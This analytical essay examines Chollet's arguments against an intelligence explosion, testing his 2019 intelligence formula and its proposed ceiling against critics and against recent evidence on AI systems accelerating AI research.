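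Anyone would find it harder to pass five tests than one, and Beger and colleagues checked only that people could solve the new puzzles in the ordinary format. But they also looked at cases where a model had written a correct program for an ARC-AGI-1 rule and then got another question about the same rule wrong. The wrong answer matched the model's own program only 21% of the time, so the models often failed to apply a rule they had already stated correctly. These models came before Astra and mostly ran at low reasoning effort, so newer ones may do better.

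Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against inferring broad ability from one type of test, or a lack of it from a few strange failures. With that caution, the ARC results are decent evidence of broad generalisation. A model that works out unfamiliar games without instructions isn't specialised the way a Go program is, and the essay's claim that every known intelligent system is specialised looks much weaker than it did in 2017. ARC Prize even defines artificial general intelligence as a system that can learn everything people can learn, as efficiently as they do.

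ARC can't reveal much about abilities beyond the human range, though, because its designers use only tasks that people can solve. Chollet found the same limitation in intelligence tests. A system with exactly human scope and one with a far broader scope could both score 100%.

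## Whether the 2019 formula puts a ceiling on intelligence

In theory, you can apply the formula in Chollet's 2019 paper to any collection of tasks, while ARC includes only tasks that people can solve. The formula could support the 2017 essay by implying either that nothing can be intelligent in general or that intelligence has a limit so close to our level that machines have little room to improve.

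Yudkowsky couldn't have tested the essay against the formula, because MIRI published his reply nearly two years before the formula appeared. Later critics of the formula have focused on the definition itself, so the comparison here is based on reading Chollet's two texts together.

### How the formula works

Chollet measures information by algorithmic complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Legg and Hutter use the same measure to weight environments. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Complexity can also be relative to something you already have. If you have one edition of a book, a program that produces the next edition from it only has to list the changes.

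For each task, Chollet sets a level of skill that counts as good enough and considers the shortest program that reaches it. Call that program S and its length H(S). Then H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when you already have X. The formula uses three quantities, each expressed as a fraction of H(S):

- Priors are the part of S that the system has before training, or [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] / H(S).
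- Experience is the relevant information that training supplies. At each step it equals H(S | current system) − H(S | current system and new data). Chollet adds up the steps and divides by H(S).
- Generalisation difficulty is the part of S you would still be missing if you had the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. It equals H(S | training solution and starting system) / H(S).

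Chollet calls a course of training a curriculum. For each curriculum that brings the system up to the required skill, he divides generalisation difficulty by priors plus experience. He weights the results by how probable each curriculum is and adds them up. He then multiplies by the skill level and by the value we place on the task, and averages over the scope:

Intelligence = average over tasks in scope of [value × skill × sum over successful curricula of (probability × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience))]

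Suppose S is 1,000 bits long. A system starts with 200 of those bits and gets the other 800 from training, so its priors are 0.2 and its experience is 0.8. If the starting system and the simplest training solution together lack 500 of the bits, generalisation difficulty is 0.5. The system has to get those 500 bits from details of the training data that the simplest solution ignores. Its score on this task, before the weighting for value and skill, is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5.

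### The choice of scope

You have to choose the tasks before you can calculate anything with the formula. If you include every possible way of labelling a set of inputs and value them all equally, the no-free-lunch theorem applies, and no learner predicts better than any other. If you include only tasks from human life, some learners do much better than others. The formula works equally well for both sets of tasks, so it isn't evidence about whether general intelligence exists. That depends on which tasks "general" should cover.

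A high score doesn't imply breadth either. Suppose a specialist system scores 0.5 on each of ten tasks and zero on everything else, while a generalist scores 0.4 on those ten and on 990 others. If only the ten tasks are in scope, the specialist averages 0.5 and the generalist 0.4. If all 1,000 are in scope, the generalist still averages 0.4, but the specialist averages 10 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.005.

Having to choose a scope is not a defect in a research tool, but it means the formula does not support the essay's denial of general intelligence.

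### The "optimality bound"

A limit on the score itself would help the essay more. Chollet argued for one in a 2026 post, and Towell replied in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*. In the passage Towell quotes, Chollet rejects the idea that intelligence is like height and that a future AI might therefore have "10,000 IQ". He calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, little is left to gain. According to Towell, Chollet also thinks human intelligence is already close to the bound, and that people can get most of a machine's advantages in speed, memory and recall from external tools.

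The ratio appears in the 2019 paper, where Chollet describes intelligence as a kind of conversion rate between information and the ability to handle new situations. The claim that humans are near the limit is new, and it matters more for an intelligence explosion, because a limit far above us would leave plenty of room for one.

Towell accepts that there is a bound and that people are close to it, but only for the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. On other kinds, Towell thinks the no-free-lunch theorem guarantees that people fall well short of the bound. The theorem doesn't guarantee this, because the problems on which people do badly could all be patternless. Chollet made much the same mistake in 2017.

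Towell's example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is better evidence. A protein's shape depends on many parts interacting at once, and people failed to solve the problem despite decades of work with supercomputers. Towell says they failed because people can consider only about seven items at a time. Writing 500 variables in a notebook doesn't let anyone think about all 500 together.

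I doubt that working memory explains as much as Towell thinks. Whether 500 coins show an odd number of heads depends on every coin, and if the coins are fair, you learn nothing about the answer by looking at only seven. But a child can find out by counting the heads one at a time. With enough paper, a person could in principle work through AlphaFold's arithmetic too, though it would take far longer than a lifetime. Much of the practical obstacle is therefore speed, which Chollet leaves out of his formula. AlphaFold also learned from a large archive of known protein structures, so it may not be especially intelligent by his definition, even though it was better than people at predicting structures.

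### Deriving a ceiling

Neither Chollet's paper nor Towell proves that the ratio has a bound. The argument below is an original derivation from the paper's definitions, and it holds only under a condition introduced in step 4.

1. After a training step, everything in the system comes from its previous state and the new data. (Any random numbers it uses can count as part of its starting state.) So the new state can't contain more information about S than the old state and the data did together.
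2. The experience at each step is therefore at least as large as the progress made, meaning the reduction in how much of S is missing.
3. Over the whole of training, experience is at least the part of S missing at the start minus the part missing at the end. The part missing at the start is 1 − priors.
4. Suppose that the system's final state fixes S, so that nothing is missing at the end. Then experience is at least 1 − priors, and priors plus experience come to at least 1.
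5. Generalisation difficulty is at most 1 − priors, because having the training solution as well as the starting system can't increase the amount that is missing.
6. The score divides a number no larger than 1 − priors by a number no smaller than 1. It is therefore at most 1 − priors.

Several of these steps hold only up to a small constant, the length of the extra code needed to combine one piece of information with another. These constants add up, so if S is 1,000 bits long and each training step adds 10 bits of slack, after a hundred steps the slack is as long as S and the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is most secure for long solutions that a system learns in few steps.

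The condition in step 4 is a bigger problem. Chollet measures priors and experience against the shortest adequate program, but a system can succeed with any adequate program. Suppose a game has two very different winning strategies, and the developers build in the one that takes longer to describe. The system might start with 5% of the information in the shorter strategy and pick up another 5% in training. If generalisation difficulty is 0.5, it scores 0.5 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 5, ten times the score of the learner in the earlier example. Chollet designed the formula not to reward built-in strategies, but this system gets its score by using one.

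Chollet could close the loophole by measuring all three quantities against the program the system actually produces. The final state always determines that program, so the bound would then hold, apart from the constants. His "optimality bound" is a reasonable idea, even though the formula as he wrote it doesn't quite provide one.

### How much room is left

How close people are to the bound is a separate question. The table compares three learners that all end up with S on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5.

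| Learner | Priors | Experience | Score | Largest possible gain with the same priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns everything the first time | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 | None |
| Needs everything twice | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.28 | 1.8 times |
| Needs everything ten times | 0.2 | 8.0 | 0.06 | 8.2 times |

If people are like the learner that needs everything twice, Chollet is right that there isn't much efficiency left to gain, but there is a lot if they are like the one that needs everything ten times. We can't tell which from the derivation, because it only puts an upper limit on the score and doesn't show how far below that limit people are.

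The other evidence that people are near the upper limit of intelligence is weak. Towell supports Chollet's claim by noting that people score about 85% on ARC and AI systems score significantly lower, but AI has since scored above 85% on the original version. GPT-6 Astra needed few moves on ARC-AGI-3, which gives little reason to think that a typical person learns a new game about as efficiently as possible. Chollet himself declined in 2019 to treat human efficiency as an upper bound.

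Even a learner that wastes no information could become far more powerful without any change in its score. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would finish a year of study in under nine hours, but its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the task would stay the same, and so would its score. In the paper, Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as things a fuller definition could include. He leaves them out because he thinks efficiency with information is the most useful focus for AI research for now.

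Leaving speed out of the formula is a fair choice for a research agenda, but it weakens any argument against an intelligence explosion. If machines are designing better machines, it matters a great deal whether a year of design work takes a year or nine hours. Chollet suggests that external tools mostly make up the difference, but this isn't obvious. A calculator speeds up a person's arithmetic, but the person still has to decide what to calculate and make sense of the answer at the usual pace. Hackett makes a related point in *The biggest mistake in AI research*, writing that anyone who has the resources to be very inefficient can "bypass intelligence entirely". Hackett means this as a criticism of AI companies, but it also means that a limit on efficiency needn't limit what a well-funded system can do.

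The treatment of priors separates the score from ability even further. Suppose a system passes on what it has learned to a successor, which starts with priors of 0.9 instead of 0.2. The successor needs only an eighth as much new information to master the task, but its score can't exceed 0.1, whereas the limit for the original system was 0.8. A series of machines could become steadily more capable in this way while their scores fell. This makes sense in a measure that tries to separate learning ability from knowledge, but it also means that a ceiling on the score doesn't imply a ceiling on what machines can achieve.

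### Gurevich's critique and the problem of measurement

The computer scientist Gurevich raises a more basic objection in his dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024). He points out that Chollet "proves no theorems" and calls the formalisation "not even sound in a sense", because its results depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language alters a complexity by at most a constant, so theorists often ignore the choice, but that constant can be arbitrarily large and can drastically change a ratio.

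Gurevich takes a task with a generalisation difficulty of 1/100. In a language where every complexity is larger by a million, the fraction becomes 1,000,001 / 1,000,100, or almost exactly 1, so the same task goes from nearly the lowest possible difficulty to nearly the highest.

The effect on the ceiling is even worse. Suppose every program in a language has to begin with a million useless bits. The system that scored 0.5 on a task with a 1,000-bit solution still has 200 bits of priors and 800 bits of experience, because Chollet calculates both by subtraction and the extra million cancels out. But the missing part that determines generalisation difficulty rises from 500 bits to 1,000,500, so the system's score becomes 1,000,500 / 1,000 = 1,000.5. Step 4 of the derivation fails in this language because even a system that already has S needs a million more bits to write it out.

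Nobody would choose such a language, and Gurevich accepts that one could in principle choose a language with very little built into it. That would restore the ceiling for long solutions. But he adds that no program can approximate algorithmic complexity to within a fixed margin. The blog post *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* raises a similar worry about finding the shortest solution, which seemed "completely uncalculateable". So even if we agree on a language and a scope, we can't simply calculate how close people are to the ceiling.

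Rough estimates might still be good enough, but Hackett argues that it is too hard to compare the resources used by very different designs, and gives this as the reason the ARC competition didn't score efficiency in 2024 and 2025. Hackett also concludes that the newer winning system was probably less intelligent by Chollet's definition, because the 2025 winners relied on even more artificial training data than the 2024 winners. I'm not sure that follows, because the 2025 puzzles were also harder, which may have raised generalisation difficulty. Without numbers for both parts of the fraction, we can't tell whether the score rose or fell.

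Gurevich himself doesn't think the mathematical problems do much harm to Chollet's approach, because he sees the formula as inspiration rather than its foundation. He likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency and considers it one sign of intelligence, but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. He also asked Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner with his own model of human learning, about the definition. Valiant replied that Chollet has a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponds to.

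Chollet says he is offering a useful definition of intelligence, not the "one true" definition. That is a good answer to the complaint that he left out creativity or emotion, but it also means that any limit that follows from the definition applies only to intelligence as he defines it. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to outdo people at intellectual work, and a system could do that by being faster, knowing more or using more data, none of which would raise its score under Chollet's formula.

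## The essay's other arguments against an intelligence explosion

In the 2017 essay, Chollet also argues against an intelligence explosion without relying on the no-free-lunch theorem. He says that a mind depends on its surroundings, that very clever people don't become very powerful, and that self-improving systems run into bottlenecks. In a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he was only questioning a dominant story, not offering a mathematical proof. It is therefore fair to treat these arguments as evidence about what is likely.

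### Body, environment and culture

Chollet compares improving only an agent's brain to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory, which doesn't make the line produce more. He says children who grew up without human company never developed human intelligence or learned to speak. He concludes that a mind can become more intelligent only if its senses and surroundings develop with it.

In the reply MIRI published, Yudkowsky says such cases show only what our ancestors' environment reliably provided. The visual cortex develops badly without light, but our ancestors all grew up with light, so there was no selection pressure for one that could develop without it. The same is true of growing up among people. Yudkowsky accepts that every learner needs some experience, but says three days of it might be enough, rather than three decades. His example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that became far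 better at Go than any human after three days of playing against itself.

Chollet's answer to this kind of example is that developers can produce skill with enough training data. A game supplies unlimited data, so even a table that stores past situations and reuses the response to the most similar one could eventually master any video game. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players of the game Dota 2, but within days of its public release, weaker players found reliable ways to beat it. By this standard, AlphaGo Zero needed a huge amount of experience, which fast computers let it gain in three days.

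That is a good point about intelligence as Chollet defines it, but it assumes that a machine can get a lot of experience quickly. An intelligence explosion depends on whether AI research is like Go, where a program can create its own practice and check its own results.

The paper best supports the environment argument when it discusses training. Chollet notes that a better curriculum makes an unchanged system show more intelligence. He also says that people acquire most of their skills and knowledge after birth, because evolution can encode very little in genes. A superb brain with nothing to learn from would therefore achieve little. But machines can share what they learn much more easily than people can. As Yudkowsky points out, every new human has to start from scratch, because nobody can copy knowledge into a brain.

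### Exceptional people

Chollet argues that if the brain mattered most, people with extraordinary IQs would solve supposedly unsolvable problems and take over the world. In the interview, he said that Einstein succeeded because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time, and that he might otherwise have remained a patent clerk. On his blog *Windows on Theory*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees that people who changed history typically needed more than intelligence. But he adds that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would still speed up scientific discovery.

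Yudkowsky objects that humans differ too little from one another to tell us much about machines. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. It couldn't have contained much new machinery either, because natural selection doesn't favour a combination of genes that very few people have. If an ability needs ten genes and half the population carries each one, only about one person in a thousand has all ten. Someone who had studied only the cleverest chimpanzees would have had no reason to expect a related species to walk on the Moon.

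Differences in ability between people are just as weak as evidence for an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they could design, so more intelligent machines should design much better machines. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the early days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

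Chollet's 2019 paper distinguishes intelligence from skill, which helps to explain why a high IQ needn't lead to great achievements. Someone can learn very efficiently and never study anything important. But developers can choose what a machine studies, and they have strong reason to choose AI design.

### Chollet's 2012 model of science

Chollet had worked out the bottleneck argument five years before the essay, in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). There he called intelligence "a meta-skill that defines your ability to gain new skills", which is close to his 2019 definition, but he based his argument on the history of science instead. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He thinks discoveries become harder so quickly that exponentially growing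 resources produce only linear progress.

Chollet models a new field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random impact from 0 to 100 and requires a random amount of effort from 0 to 100. Researchers arrive one at a time with 100 points of effort each, and choose the discoveries that give the most total impact. The first researcher takes the important discoveries that require little effort, and the others choose from what is left. Over 100 simulations, the first three researchers had average total impacts of 801, 310 and 246. Chollet concluded that impact falls exponentially.

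His figures don't fit that conclusion. In an exponential decline, impact would fall by the same proportion each time, but here it falls by 61% and then by 21%. A calculation that is not Chollet's gives a better fit. It assumes that the first k researchers together make every discovery whose impact is more than t times its effort, where t is at least 1. On average, these discoveries take about 1,667/t² points of effort in total and produce about 3,333/t points of impact. The researchers have 100 × k points of effort available, so t² is about 16.67/k, and their total impact is about 816 × √k.

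| Researcher | Chollet's simulation | Square-root rule | Exponential decline based on the first two results |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 801 | 816 | 801 |
| Second | 310 | 338 | 310 |
| Third | 246 | 259 | 120 |

The difference matters because Chollet used exponential decline to predict how a self-improving AI would progress. He imagined an AI that researches AI and builds each finding into itself. The more it knows, the faster it works, but each finding is worth a fixed proportion less than the one before. Its total knowledge therefore approaches a limit, its speed levels off, and its rate of progress falls towards zero.

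Under the square-root rule, each doubling of knowledge takes four times as much effort as the previous one. If the AI's speed doubles whenever its knowledge doubles, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress is linear. If its speed quadruples, every doubling takes the same time and progress is exponential. If its speed more than quadruples, progress is faster than exponential. So Chollet's picture of a scientific field allows an explosion if knowledge speeds up research enough, at least until the good discoveries start to run out.

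Discoveries must run out eventually in Chollet's model because he assumed there were finitely many. But he accepted that an AI could make exponential progress at first if there were enough big discoveries, and an intelligence explosion only has to last until machines are far ahead of people. He also admitted he used random numbers because he had no data, and told readers to treat the model as "something you've read on a random blog".

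Chollet later added a note citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen for supporting data. As he described it in the interview, experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years, and the overall rate of progress looked flat in physics, biology and medicine. But he also suggested that spending on science adjusts to keep progress linear, because that is what the scientific community expects. If so, the flat rate partly reflects how much people chose to invest, and we can't infer from it what would happen if machines added research effort much faster.

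Barak thinks scientific progress is accelerating, not linear, though he gives no measurements. He argues that scientific results become tools for more science. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which help physicists run simulations. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear, but blames human bureaucracy. He cites the growth of the world economy against Chollet's wider claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. Personal investing, one of Chollet's own examples of a self-improving system, also fits that claim poorly because compound interest is exponential.

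### Harder ideas and slow cycles

Thorstad makes a more careful case than Chollet. He leaves open the possibility of an intelligence explosion, but says that anyone who expects growth to continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people needs very strong evidence. There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chips kept improving only because companies spent far more on research. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems, not from the researchers.

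He also explains how a single bottleneck can limit a whole process. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of the work as much as they like but can't speed up the rest, the whole job gets at most ten times faster. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, points out that even a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year, along with many of the dangers of an explosion.

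The Forethought analysis also shows what has to be true for harder ideas to prevent an explosion. It uses an economic model in which A is the efficiency of AI systems that do research. As A rises, the same computers can do the work of more researchers. If the amount of computing power stays fixed, A grows at a rate proportional to

A^(1 + λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many researchers do twice as much, and lower if they get in each other's way. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is larger than β, and slower if λ is smaller. The square-root rule has a β of 2, so with a λ of 1 the exponent is zero and growth is linear. Thorstad's evidence shows that β is above zero, but not whether it is larger than λ.

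Another limit is the time each round of improvement takes. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the last, there are infinitely many doublings within four years. But if no round can take less than a month, at most 48 rounds fit into those four years, however large the gain from each. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore treats growth towards infinity as unlikely. It describes a plausible path in which progress accelerates as machines take over the research, continues exponentially at machine speed, and finally levels off. Chollet is right that growth has to stop eventually, but it could stop long after machines have overtaken people.

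Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance, and cites ratings in chess and Go. But these ratings measure playing strength on a logarithmic scale, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. The same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the scale. Thorstad suggests Chollet's 2019 definition as one way to measure intelligence, but a score with a ceiling could hide large gains in research ability.

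### Self-improvement in the 2019 framework

Chollet's framework can describe one round of AI design. In each task, a system writes a program, the program responds to situations, and a scoring function rates the responses. If the task were to design an AI, the response could be the code for a new system and the score could be an estimate of that system's intelligence. Chollet writes that creating an intelligent system can be treated as an optimisation problem, with a computable approximation of his formula as the goal.

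In an intelligence explosion, each new system takes over the job of designing the next one, and Chollet's framework doesn't include that step. A system can update itself while it learns, but Chollet resets it before each new task for simplicity, so it would forget what it had learned from designing its first successor. He says researchers could easily extend the framework to lifelong learning, but they would still need to know how much better a slightly more intelligent designer is at designing AI, which they can't get from the formula. The 2019 paper therefore neither supports nor weakens the bottleneck argument.

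### AI systems doing AI research

The essay's boldest claim about bottlenecks is that "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky replied by imagining AI researchers' brains running a thousand times faster. He guessed that progress might speed up only fiftyfold, because experiments would still take time, but he thought that was plenty. AI systems now do some of the researchers' work, which provides evidence on whether human thinking was holding research back.

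The most direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). METR found that AI capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. It saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

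If that is right, human brains were a significant bottleneck, and the essay was wrong about this. The finding is uncertain because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of the pace also fits the fast start that Chollet allowed for in 2012. According to the Forethought analysis, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because growth could change later.

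In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI said that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably wouldn't speed up as much because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

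In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that coding agents were accelerating AI research but that their performance was still uneven. Weak spots limit how much agents can speed up research. By Thorstad's arithmetic, if agents did half of the research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. But the weak spots may not last, since OpenAI said in September that its agents were succeeding more often, even as their tasks became more complex.

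METR's broader tests show a similar unevenness. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's estimates of how long a task AI models can complete, measured by the time human testers need. In METR's original estimates, that length doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answers. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

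So part of AI research resembles Go, because a program can practise and check its own results. Choosing good questions still depends on judgement, which is harder to train, so judgement is the best current candidate for the kind of bottleneck Chollet had in mind. The METR tests don't show whether this bottleneck will last or how much it slows research in practice, since people can supply the judgement while machines do the rest.

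Chollet's position has been less absolute than the essay's original title suggested. In the 2019 interview he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" and said people can accelerate any problem-solving process. But he expected new bottlenecks to prevent an explosion. He didn't think human-level AI was close, but saw no reason it wouldn't arrive eventually. In his 2026 post he relied instead on the idea that human intelligence is already near its upper limit.
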